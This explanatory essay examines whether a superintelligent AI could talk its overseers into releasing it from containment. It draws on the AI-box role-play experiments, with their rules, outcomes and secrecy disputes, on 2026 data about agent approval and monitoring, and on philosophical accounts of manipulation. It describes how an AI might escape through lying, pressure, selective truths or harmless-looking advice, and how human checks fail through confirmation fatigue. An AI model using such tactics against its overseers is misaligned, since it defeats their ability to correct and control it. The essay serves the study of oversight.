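# Could a superintelligence defeat human oversight by persuasion alone, and what counts as cheating?

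## What exactly is being claimed?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including social ones such as bargaining and argument. Nobody has built one yet. People who expect one have long proposed keeping control by confining it, which means running it on an isolated machine, reading what it writes, and giving it more freedom only once its makers are sure it is safe. This arrangement is called a containment scheme, or box, and includes every physical, technical and human barrier that limits what the AI can affect. Oversight is people's power to monitor an AI, refuse its requests, correct it and shut it down. An overseer is anyone who holds part of that power.

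The standard objection to confinement is that an AI is useful only if its overseers read what it writes, and that a superintelligence could use the conversation to talk them into giving up control. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, wants or decides through communication alone, whether or not that communication is honest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a mailing-list message, presents the dispute as a dialogue between two unnamed people. The first wants to keep the AI in sealed hardware, able to communicate only with its original programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The second thinks this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a smarter one would convince the programmers to let it out, however good the hardware: "Humans are not secure." The first doesn't see how talk alone could persuade someone unwilling to release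 the AI, since that person can always say no. The second replies that the AI "would make you want to let it out", and offers to settle the question by role-play, with at least two hours of chat and ten dollars at stake.

Most of the disagreement is about the answer "I can always refuse." A person who says this is right that refusing always remains an option. The other side can accept this and still predict that, after enough talk, the person won't want to refuse. If so, stronger containment wouldn't help, and a firm resolution made the night before may not either.

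In his rules for the AI-box experiment, a role-play, Yudkowsky stated two disputed claims and called both "very strong". One is that a "transhuman" AI, meaning one beyond human ability, can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. The other is the sceptic's claim that they cannot imagine how even such an AI could persuade them once they have made up their mind. The two claims are not opposites. A sceptic who loses the role-play has learned something about their own firmness and imagination, but there might still be people whom no AI could move.

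### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than the dialogue. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequences. Vinge was arguing with the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that rules or physical confinement would let people examine a superhuman machine's results and use them safely.

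Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". Suppose, he wrote, that you are locked in your house with only limited data access to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free. At that ratio, the prisoner has about 114 years for every hour the masters deliberate. The masters still read at their own pace, however, so the prisoner gets more time to prepare but no extra conversation. Vinge also expected that rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would make it plainly less able than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would then favour the rival.

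*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) later examined a narrower design, the "Oracle AI", which does nothing except answer questions, and found "considerable challenges" even there. The basic difficulty is that an answer somebody acts on affects the world, and the person reading it may have no independent way to check it.

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and one of the three, brought the argument to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), distinguishes two ways of boxing an AI. Physical containment prevents it from acting on its surroundings. Informational containment restricts what flows in and out, and in the extreme case the AI can only answer typed questions with yes or no. Bostrom doubted that even this would be secure,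 because the AI could manipulate the people questioning it, though Danaher grants that one-word answers would make this difficult. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of the book, quotes the line "Human beings are not secure systems," which is almost word for word what Yudkowsky had written twelve years before.

*Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom likens the gap between a supercomputer and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

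### Three strengths of the claim

"An AI could talk its way out" covers at least three assertions, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

1. The weak claim: an AI could sometimes talk some overseers round.
2. The middle claim: given time, an AI could talk most overseers round.
3. The strong claim: a superintelligence could talk any overseer round, however firmly resolved, by text alone.

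One well-documented case is enough to establish the weak claim, and no number of refusals can refute it. It is easy to believe because people talk others out of their passwords and savings every day. Even the weak claim can be enough for a disaster, depending on how the overseers share their power. Suppose each of twenty people can release the AI alone, and the AI has a 5% chance of persuading each one. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one person releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If three people must all agree to release it, the probability is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But assuming independence makes the three-person arrangement look safer than it is, because an argument that works on one engineer may well work on a colleague with the same training and worries, and the first might help to convince the second.

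The middle claim concerns a rate, so testing it requires measurement. A good test would need people who resemble actual overseers in knowledge and in what they stand to lose, a stated length of contact, and a persuader of known ability. Experiments with existing AI systems can provide part of this. A superintelligence should be able to do whatever a weaker system can, so the results set a lower bound on its abilities but are little help in estimating how much more it could do. Much also depends on the outcome measured, since moving someone's opinion a few percentage points on a survey is a much smaller effect than getting them to do something they have promised not to do.

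The strong claim covers every overseer, so a single one who held out indefinitely against a real superintelligence would refute it. Nobody can run that test today. If a human plays the AI and fails, that proves little, because a superintelligence might have succeeded. A win is an example that supports the weak claim, and it gives some reason to take the other two more seriously. Yudkowsky called the results of his own role-plays "strictly anecdotal evidence".

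Theory can also bear on the strong claim, which has two parts. The first is that for every person, however resolute they are at the time, some sequence of text would lead them to release the AI. The second is that the AI can find that sequence, from what it knows of the person, before they stop reading. Someone could accept the first part and doubt the second.

### What oversight consists of in 2026

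The 2002 dialogue has a single text channel, and the rules of the role-play give the one person at the other end sole power to release the AI. Oversight of AI systems now in use is more spread out. The best figures concern agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them run code, send messages or take other actions.

Approval of individual actions comes closest to the guard's yes or no. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, its coding agent, which at that time asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in. The company also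 sampled nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions that its customers' agents take. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model made these classifications without access to everything customers had built around it.

The rise in automatic approval probably comes more from growing trust and convenience than from anything the agent said in its own favour. This complicates the claim, because people hand over control in small pieces without anyone arguing for it, and there may be no single moment when an overseer lets the AI out.

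Manual approval is also a weaker check than it sounds. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported a test that Anthropic published in August on 1,053 paid developers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. By Anthropic's figures, an automated check would have blocked 89% of those actions, and the company made that check the default for new sessions on most of its plans. Nobody had persuaded the developers that the command was safe. Willison, a software developer, attributes such failures to confirmation fatigue, which sets in when people have to click "OK" every few steps. An overseer can therefore fail without being persuaded of anything, and a study of how well people resist argument would not detect that failure.

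Other checks take place after the event. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described an AI monitor that reviews the tool use and internal reasoning of OpenAI's own coding agents after a session ends and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. This review can't stop the session it concerns. Its advantage over the guard at the terminal is that the reviewer reads a record and doesn't have to talk to the agent, so the agent can't adapt to the reviewer's doubts.

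*Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who felt that Bostrom had given too little thought to simply pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. His objection is more convincing for one machine in a laboratory than for a model that runs on networked machines in many places and has customers who rely on it. Pulling the plug also requires somebody who wants to do it, and a persuasive AI would try to talk them out of it.

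A persuader today may have to get past several people and some software that does not tire, rather than the single guard of 2002. But many agents already have tools and network access that the sealed box was supposed to deny them, and the people in charge give each decision far less attention than a guard would with only one decision to make.

### Through the overseer's mind, or around it

An AI could escape oversight by influencing an overseer so that they choose to give it what it wants. It could also use outside routes, acting on the hardware, the software or the surroundings in ways that work whatever the overseer thinks. *Superintelligence 8* gives Bostrom's list of the "superpowers" that would help an AI take control, which has separate entries for social manipulation and hacking and includes escape from human control as a use of both. Yudkowsky also allowed for outside routes. In a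 later essay, *shut up and do the impossible*, he wrote that a superintelligence will simply persuade you to release it, "if, indeed, it doesn't do something even more creative than that".

Evidence about one kind of route doesn't carry over to the other. An AI's escape through a software flaw doesn't show how persuasive it is, and an incorruptible overseer offers little protection if the AI has an open network connection. The defences differ too, since securing the software doesn't make an overseer harder to persuade.

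A teenager who lies about going to the library still works by influencing what the parent believes. This is manipulation, meaning persuasion that works by deceiving the listener or bypassing their judgment. Rational persuasion uses true reasons and evidence that the listener can inspect and reject. Vinge's prisoner is harder to classify, because the masters act on its helpful advice without ever deciding to release anybody. Vinge counts this as an escape, but it would not be a win under Yudkowsky's rules for the role-play, which require the AI to obtain a voluntary decision to let it go.

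This is why "could it win?" has no answer until somebody specifies the allowed moves, meaning the actions the rules let the AI take. If the AI may use only rational persuasion, an overseer who releases it after weighing true reasons may have made no mistake, so "defeat" seems the wrong word. If it may also lie, its advantage in knowledge matters much more, because the overseer can't check most of what it says. If it may use threats and payments, much depends on what it can credibly do or give. And if it may act on the machine itself, it might never need to persuade anyone, so its escape wouldn't show whether persuasion alone is enough. Two people who disagree about whether a superintelligence could talk its way out may only be assuming different allowed moves. Yudkowsky wrote down his rules after the first two role-plays, both of which he ran with almost no agreed rules.

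## What did the AI-box experiments test, and what do they show?

Yudkowsky posted the rules in July 2002, and most later players have used them or a close variant. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, the overseer who can let it out. They exchange typed messages for an agreed minimum time, usually two hours. The AI wins if the gatekeeper releases it, and the gatekeeper wins by still refusing when the time is up. Yudkowsky wanted to settle a disputed question rather than design a fair contest, and he was ready to accept as an answer that one side had no chance.

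Almost every rule makes a player's job easier or harder than it would be with a real AI, so the strength of a win as evidence depends on whether the rules helped or hindered the winner overall.

### Rules that bind the AI

The AI player may not bring real-world payment or threats into the conversation. *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article that reproduces this part of the rules, gives the examples of offering $100 after the game and hiring thugs. The one exception is the "handicap", a sum the players agree on in advance, which the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out. Inside the story, the AI may make any promise or threat, and it may lie.

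This rule handicaps the AI, because a real superintelligence might have a cure for cancer to offer, while both players know that any cure offered in the game is fictional. But without the rule, a win might show only that the gatekeeper could be bribed.

The gatekeeper also has to release the AI deliberately. Getting the gatekeeper to type "you are out" in answer to some other question doesn't count. Obtaining something that would free the AI in practice, such as a limited internet connection, doesn't count either if the gatekeeper hasn't decided to let it go. Both rules work against the AI, since a real one would have no reason to care how it got out.

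An account of a game the AI player lost, posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum about AI and rationality, shows how much the second of these rules can matter. The AI player spent two hours and twenty minutes with an anonymous gatekeeper and complained that it was like dealing with a bureaucracy. The law forbade one test, a colleague had to approve another, and everything took three times as long as it should have. The gatekeeper never released the AI, but by the end had given it access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and had agreed to a release of nanobots into the atmosphere. Under the rules the gatekeeper still won, and apparently found the game uninteresting. The player admitted that in real life these concessions would amount to being out of the box.

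Yudkowsky had foreseen the difficulty. In one of the future variants he suggested, the AI can also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a "Trojan Horse" gift, and a third person judges whether that has happened. He warned that such a game would need far more time.

### Rules that bind the gatekeeper

Yudkowsky's rules require the gatekeeper to keep talking until the minimum time is up, but as written this requirement is easy to meet. Tuxedage, a pseudonymous LessWrong user who became the most active player after Yudkowsky, objected in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013) that a gatekeeper could type "k" after every message without reading any of them, or browse Facebook in the meantime. Tuxedage therefore wrote stricter rules, under which the gatekeeper must read and answer and may not do anything else at the same time, and acknowledged that these changes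 favour the AI slightly. A real overseer could walk away from the terminal, but would presumably have to come back the next day, and two hours is short compared with months of shifts.

Gatekeepers also may not avoid the conversation by making demands that are impossible to simulate. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both must treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. By default, the AI player decides the results of tests and other events in the story.

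A role-play could hardly work without these rules, but they deprive the gatekeeper of some of the best protections a real overseer has. Sensible people who can't find the flaw in an argument usually sleep on it, look up what others have said and ask somebody they trust before changing their minds. The gatekeeper in the game has nobody else to ask, and the AI player is allowed to report that the world's best scientists have checked the argument and found no mistake. The gatekeeper can still say no, but without the outside information that would normally justify it.

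The AI also can't lose before its time is up unless it concedes, so the gatekeeper can't destroy it for asking to be free, as real overseers could. Yudkowsky later proposed a harder version in which the gatekeeper can end the game at any time by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told friends beforehand that they will do so immediately. He hadn't played it, but gave himself a decent chance of winning if the stakes were large enough. Several people replied that there is no reason to build an AI if you mean to destroy it before reading its first sentence.

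Other rules favour the gatekeeper, who may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The gatekeeper also makes the final decision on whether the AI player kept to the rules. When a critic asked what would stop the AI player from lying about the agreement itself, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, answered that the AI player hasn't won until the gatekeeper sends the message announcing it. He argued that the AI player can't break the rules without the gatekeeper's consent, and added, "If you can get consent, that shows something in itself."

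In the experiments, one person decides alone whether to release the AI, which is probably their largest departure from reality. The AI's task is easier because no colleague has to agree and no employer will punish a mistake.

The last important rule is that neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree to.

### The games

Yudkowsky played five games, always as the AI. Nathan Russell released him in March 2002, and David McFadzean did so that July. Each had said beforehand that he couldn't imagine what an AI might say to persuade him, and losing cost Russell only $10 and McFadzean only $20. People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release him. By his account in *shut up and do the impossible*, he checked that they could afford to lose the money, played three of them, won the first game and lost the next two. He then stopped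 because "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." Russell Wallace, one of the two gatekeepers who beat him, took the question of releasing the AI seriously but recalled that "at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

Tuxedage lost a first game as the AI in January 2013 and played five more that year. In the first of these, Tuxedage won as gatekeeper when the AI player gave up after an hour and twenty minutes. Tuxedage then won two games as the AI, one against SoundLogic, who had won every previous game as gatekeeper, and one against a player called DEA7TH. Many people then issued challenges, and Tuxedage accepted the two highest bidders to find out whether the wins had come from skill or luck. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that both bidders held out, and gives Tuxedage's record as three wins and three losses. That record includes the win as gatekeeper,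 so Tuxedage won two games and lost three as the AI.

Two other players later published accounts of their games. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) described a game the AI won and, unusually, published the log. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024), a software engineer who had been sure losing was impossible, described a game against a housemate called Ra. They sat in separate rooms and communicated only by text for about four hours.

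| AI player | Gatekeeper | Money | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 to gatekeeper for holding out | 2 hours or more | Released |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 to gatekeeper for holding out | Not given | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars | Not given | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars | Not given | Held |
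| Yudkowsky | D. Alex | Thousands of dollars | Not given | Held |
| Tuxedage | Leotal | Not given | About 6 hours | Held |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not given | 1 hour 20 minutes | Held; AI conceded |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more if released | Not given | Released |
| Tuxedage | DEA7TH | Not given | Not given | Released |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 if released | 2 hours 30 minutes | Held |
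| Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 if released | 5 hours | Held |
| LessWrong user | Anonymous | Not given | 2 hours 20 minutes | Held |
| Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Released; log published |
| Ra | Datawitch | None | About 4 hours | Released |

That makes seven releases in fourteen games, but this is not an estimate of how often the AI wins, because people write up games that surprise them and few report that they simply refused for two hours. Several commenters on Datawitch's post mentioned that they had once won as gatekeeper, one of them "with ease", and one suspected publication bias for this reason. Tuxedage thought in 2013 that the AI had won only rarely among the many games people had played. Yudkowsky's own page also omits his last three games, which he says he never got around to listing, so it shows two wins and no losses.

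Tuxedage also asked players for forecasts. SoundLogic gave the AI a 10% chance and released it. Alexei gave it 2%, the anonymous gatekeeper gave it less than 1%, and neither released it. Tuxedage had expected to beat these two with probabilities of 90% and 85%, so Tuxedage was the overconfident player in those games. After playing, all three gatekeepers put Tuxedage's chance of beating an average person at between 80% and 90%, though two of them had just won. Alexei reported coming close to losing a couple of times, and concluded that whether you can think of a persuasive argument is a terrible guide to how likely you are to be persuaded. Tuxedage wondered whether people who gave such testimonials might be rationalising the hundreds of dollars they had paid for a game.

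### What a win is supposed to prove

Yudkowsky's stated aim in 2002 was only to show sceptics who couldn't imagine giving in that they were wrong about themselves. A single loss by such a sceptic is quite strong evidence of this, because the sceptic's confidence rested on not being able to imagine giving in, and losing the game showed that this was a failure of imagination.

The wider inference is that a superintelligence should be able to persuade some real overseers to release it. A human of ordinary ability talked a forewarned person into a release within a few hours, and a superintelligence would be at least as persuasive as that human and have more time. The claim about the superintelligence is hard to dispute, but the inference also relies on the questionable assumption that a player who types the words in a game is doing the same sort of thing as an overseer who frees a dangerous machine.

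Most of the later games don't test the narrow claim. Tuxedage observed that, unlike Yudkowsky's early opponents, these gatekeepers already believed that a real AI might beat them. Before playing, SoundLogic put the chance of that at 30%, the anonymous gatekeeper at 50% and Alexei at 99%, while Datawitch was certain of it. Yudkowsky likewise thought that the people who offered him thousands of dollars were merely curious. The two games from 2002 are therefore still the clearest tests of someone who thinks no AI could persuade them, but they had only $10 and $20 at stake and took place before the rules existed.

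SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who released the AI played by Tuxedage, later had second thoughts. When commenters asked whether the release still seemed right, SoundLogic said no, "after a fair bit of thought", and described having gone through something like a phase of wanting to let the AI out. This is little comfort for a real containment scheme, because a temporary wish to release the AI is enough for it to get out. But it does suggest that the pressure of the conversation mattered, and that requiring a few days between the decision and the release might have changed the result.

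### Secrecy and the possibility of collusion

The rule against publishing transcripts is probably the main reason people distrust the results. Yudkowsky explained the rule in July 2002, in another message to the same mailing list. He expected that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them, and would talk themselves into believing that they couldn't be persuaded. He added, apparently as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password".

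His prediction has some support. When pinkgothic's log appeared, one reader commented that, if worried about a hostile AI, they would never do what this gatekeeper did, which is the reaction Yudkowsky feared. But the same reader also reacted as he wanted, finding the log a very convincing picture of what would really happen and thinking that the AI wouldn't even need to be superintelligent.

Critics have a good answer to Yudkowsky's reason for keeping the records secret. A reader may feel immune to an argument and still see that it would work on somebody else, and the safety of a real containment scheme depends on whoever is on duty. In the forum discussion *AI in a box*, Arepo (2011) suspected that Yudkowsky was relying on one trick that works only on the unprepared. Arepo argued that if Yudkowsky had several methods, he could reveal a few of them, show that he could still win, and remove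 the "air of stage magic". But Yudkowsky has written, in his only hint about his method, that there was no clever special trick and that he did it "the hard way". The wiki article makes the more general complaint that keeping the records secret is contrary to scientific method.

Later players have given a different reason for secrecy. Datawitch said things to Ra that they wouldn't want on a public forum, and thinks the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. A gatekeeper who knows strangers will read the log also has an extra reason not to give in. These are reasonable grounds for protecting the players, but they don't help outsiders who want to know what happened.

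An outsider might doubt that the AI won at all. One commenter on Datawitch's post objected that, under the secrecy rule, a gatekeeper's report of releasing the AI is weak evidence. The gatekeeper might have taken a bribe to say so, or decided that a false report would do some good. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread that Byzantine Laser started, a scientist asked why anyone should believe the games took place when there was no log, publication or witness. A poster called Arenamontanus vouched for the sincerity of some of the people involved, but conceded that readers would then have to judge Arenamontanus's credibility too.

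Yudkowsky's losses are evidence against outright fraud, because someone who had arranged his wins with friendly opponents would have had no reason to then play two games for large sums and lose both. Tuxedage took more explicit precautions by playing a stranger, giving the proceeds to MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, and having the gatekeeper from an earlier game read the log and confirm that nobody broke the rules. These precautions help somewhat, but the reader of the log belonged to the same small community, and a gatekeeper who thought well of MIRI may not have minded sending it $40.

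A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested that a trusted third party read the log and publish only the answers to a few questions, such as whether there was a bribe and whether the gatekeeper gave in to make a point about AI safety. That would resolve most of the suspicion and keep the conversation private.

### Low stakes and make-believe

Hal Finney, a cryptographer, replied on the mailing list a day after the rules appeared (Finney, 2002). He was impressed that two hours of talk could change a firm mind, but wondered how firm the gatekeepers' minds had been. He pointed out that they had declared their commitment without anyone knowing what they imagined would happen if they broke it, or why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He proposed that other people interview each gatekeeper in public beforehand and urge them to refuse to let the AI out, so that readers could judge how determined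 the person was before the game started.

The record suggests that the gatekeeper's motive matters. In the four games where the gatekeeper is known to have had $40 or less at stake, including Datawitch's with no money at all, the AI got out every time. In the five where the gatekeeper stood to lose hundreds or thousands of dollars, it got out once. Carl Shulman, the gatekeeper who let it out, later explained that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky couldn't win against anyone with a real motive outside the game, whether money or reputation.

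Nine games that weren't randomly selected can't establish a pattern like this, and the games differed in more than their stakes. Alexei had negotiated a change that gave the gatekeeper control over the facts of the story. The anonymous gatekeeper had studied Tuxedage's earlier posts and saw a large chance that they would otherwise have given in. Still, a real overseer would presumably care more about the outcome than Datawitch did, so the games without stakes are a poor guide to how an overseer would behave.

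A bet may not make the game more realistic, though. If the gatekeeper comes to believe that releasing the AI would be best for everyone in the story, a player with $5,000 at stake still has a reason to refuse, however good the AI's case is. An overseer who believed the same of a real AI would have a reason to release it. A cash bet imitates the penalties for an unauthorised release but not the benefits of a friendly AI, and Shulman pointed out that in reality there would be both.

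Pretence is harder to correct for. Datawitch knew all along that releasing Ra would not end the world, so a commenter asked what the result could show about someone who thought it might. Datawitch replied that the gatekeeper's task is also much easier in the game, because it lasts two hours instead of indefinitely, the AI can get out only through a voluntary release, and the opponent isn't superintelligent. These differences may not cancel out, and Datawitch claimed only that the wins are weak evidence. Another commenter, who had once won as gatekeeper, could imagine giving in to a stranger just because losing would be less unpleasant than staying online for the rest of the two hours. Such a release is valid under the rules but provides hardly any evidence about how an overseer who fears a catastrophe would act.

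Someone could test this cheaply by accepting a bet offered under the same post. One reader offered to play gatekeeper against anybody and stake $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000, or up to ten times as much on both sides. A second reader offered similar odds. At ten to one, the bet is worth taking for any AI player who thinks their chance of winning is above about 9%. One potential opponent declined because they expected to lose.

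### Is the value of publicity a fair argument?

People have been guessing how Yudkowsky won since 2002. One guess, which has led to a dispute about what the rules permit, is that the gatekeeper let the AI out because a public win for it might make researchers take the danger more seriously. A gatekeeper who wants that has a reason to release the AI even if its arguments in the role-play are worthless.

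Some people consider it cheating for the AI player to appeal to the effect the result would have on public opinion. They cite the ban on real-world considerations and argue that an AI player who talks about the experiment has stepped out of character, against the spirit of the exercise. Others read the ban as covering only what the AI player arranges, such as a payment, whereas the effect on public opinion would follow anyway. They also argue that because the gatekeeper may drop out of character, the rules don't confine the conversation to the story. Arepo thought such an appeal was contrary to the spirit of the game but compatible with everything Yudkowsky had said about it. Yudkowsky has denied violating that spirit.

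The wording of the ban could support either reading, but a win that relied on this appeal is weaker evidence about real AIs than one that didn't. A real boxed AI couldn't use the appeal, because its release would not be a demonstration. If a gatekeeper gave in for the sake of publicity, the result would reflect the opinions of people who play the game and wouldn't show how they would guard a real AI. Because the logs are secret, nobody outside the games can rule this out for any particular win.

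### Why don't prisoners talk their way out?

Prison guards have faced a similar test for centuries. Inmates have years to persuade them and every reason to try, yet very few go free that way. A colleague of Arenamontanus raised this as a counterexample to the AI-box results, and a commenter on Datawitch's post wrote that the game takes place a million times a day and the prisoners lose almost every time.

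Someone who works in a hospital system objected that prisoner escapes are more common than people think, citing two alerts they had received about prisoners who slipped away from their escorts during medical treatment. But those prisoners didn't persuade their guards of anything, so their escapes don't weaken the comparison as it applies to persuasion.

Arenamontanus attributed the difference to how prisons divide power. A prisoner has to get past a system that punishes disloyal guards, checks their decisions and enforces its own rules, which can be much harder than convincing one person. Byzantine Laser added that a sympathetic guard on the cell block would still have to get the prisoner past an unsympathetic one at the front door. A third poster noted that psychologists regularly talk to prisoners but aren't given the keys. The AI-box experiment deliberately leaves out these safeguards,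 so its results may exaggerate what a human could achieve against a well-run institution, even if every reported win is genuine.

The comparison may not be very reassuring about a superintelligence. Prisoners are on average no cleverer than their guards. A prison also doesn't need to act on a prisoner's advice, whereas the makers of a confined AI want to use what it tells them. Arenamontanus warned that following some harmless-looking advice could free the AI without any guard letting it out. Prisoners are supposed to be able to talk their way to release at parole hearings, and a poster in the same thread doubted that parole boards are hard to fool. An AI whose makers plan to release it once it convinces them it is safe is like a prisoner who is always before the parole board.

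### A gatekeeper who lost and still favours boxing

Shulman released the AI but still advocated confinement "where it makes sense". On this view, the chats are informative, but they don't show that Yudkowsky is inhumanly persuasive or that boxing is useless. Shulman expected confinement to work better with systems only modestly beyond human ability, and thought it took little enough effort to be worth using with a wider range of systems.

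Another commenter replied to Shulman that the AI doesn't need to win most of the time. If it has a 1% chance of talking an overseer into switching off the other safeguards, then no improvement to those safeguards can bring the total risk below 1%. Shulman answered that this holds only if the AI makes the attempt. A prisoner who faces execution for a failed escape may not try at 1% odds, and people might design an AI that wouldn't either, especially if it had a fairly good alternative. The other commenter countered that prisoners do try under such conditions when things are bad enough, and that an AI doesn't have to be risk-seeking to take a 1% chance if that is its best option. Shulman suggested trying to make the other 99% "fairly good" for the AI.

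## Which moves count as persuasion, and which as cheating?

Shulman suggests a trade in which the people running the box would give the AI something it values and the AI would leave the box alone. An AI could also propose its own trades, give honest reasons, lie, play on an overseer's guilt or make threats. Philosophers have long tried to distinguish these kinds of influence, partly because consent depends on the difference. A patient who agrees to an operation after hearing true reasons has consented, but most medical ethicists would doubt the consent of a patient whose doctor lied or made threats. An overseer's decision to release an AI is open to the same doubt.

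### Reasons, tricks and pressure

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "influence" as its broadest term. Influence includes coercion, which relies on incentives too strong to resist; exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances; and persuasion, which a person can at least in theory resist. Persuasion is divided into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits mental biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which means instilling false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation, but people can also manipulate without saying anything false, for instance by playing on someone's emotions.

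Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean only rational persuasion. On that usage, an AI that lied to get out wouldn't have persuaded anybody, and it would be much harder to show that a superintelligence could win by persuasion alone. The broader usage fits the dispute better, because Yudkowsky's imaginary AI was always free to lie.

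Philosophers still disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantively revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, each of which faces counterexamples.

Some theories say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising as they are popularly imagined. A more promising version defines manipulation as hidden influence, but that leaves out a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Counting all non-rational influence is too broad, because it would include dressing up for a job interview.

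Another family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt, or too much attention to something unimportant. This describes Iago's treatment of Othello well. It doesn't easily cover nagging and peer pressure, which needn't create a faulty state of mind.

Pressure accounts explain those cases well. They place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, as when a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. But pressure can't explain why a smooth, friendly lie is manipulative, and most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

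Manipulation can be defined as either trickery or pressure, but that leaves open what the two have in common. Robert Noggle argues that both work by inducing a mistake, since people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks no definition is possible, because cases resemble the clear examples to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, finding the particular feature people object to matters more than defining manipulation.

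These disagreements affect how we judge a boxed AI. Suppose it asks for release every day for a year, politely and without saying anything untrue, until an overseer gives in to make it stop. Under a pressure account, this is manipulation, but under a trickery account it probably isn't. The commenter who could imagine giving in to a stranger in the role-play just to end an unpleasant evening was describing a smaller version of this.

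El-Sayed and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by listing mechanisms that someone checking transcripts could look for one at a time. They rank each by how likely it is to damage a person's decision-making process, regardless of the outcome, and acknowledge that the ranking is inexact. Deception and openly manipulative strategies such as fearmongering rank highest. Building rapport, seeming human and changing how choices are presented fall in the middle, and personalisation ranks lowest. An AI that fits true reasons to its listener's concerns is doing what a good teacher does, although the same skill makes a manipulator more effective.

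A sound process doesn't guarantee a good result, either. Their example is a person who accepts good reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. An overseer could be in the same position about nearly everything a superintelligence knows.

### A true but selective argument

Suppose the AI's case for release contains only true and relevant statements but leaves out the facts that count against it. El-Sayed and colleagues class such cherry-picking as a way of altering someone's choices, so it gets an intermediate rank. Accounts of manipulation disagree about it. It isn't manipulation on accounts that require pressure, but it is on accounts that require hidden influence, provided the overseer doesn't know that the AI selected the facts. Trickery accounts could also count it as manipulation, because the overseer is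 attending to the wrong things even if each of their beliefs is true. But proponents of those accounts disagree about whether the speaker must regard the result as faulty or whether it only has to be faulty in fact. An AI that sincerely thought the missing facts unimportant would be manipulating the overseer only on the second view.

The AI could argue in its defence that nobody can mention everything. A superintelligence would know far more than its overseers could read, so it would have to select. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in presentation that steer people's choices, make a similar argument: a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a story about a man on a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. He uses the crowding as cover to bump his rival for a job out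 of the closing doors. He isn't excused because some bumping was inevitable, and the same reasoning applies to an AI that has to select facts but selects them to get a release.

This distinction answers the ethical question better than it helps the overseer, who sees only the text. A fair summary and a slanted one might look the same, because the overseer can inspect the reasons the AI gives but not what it has left out.

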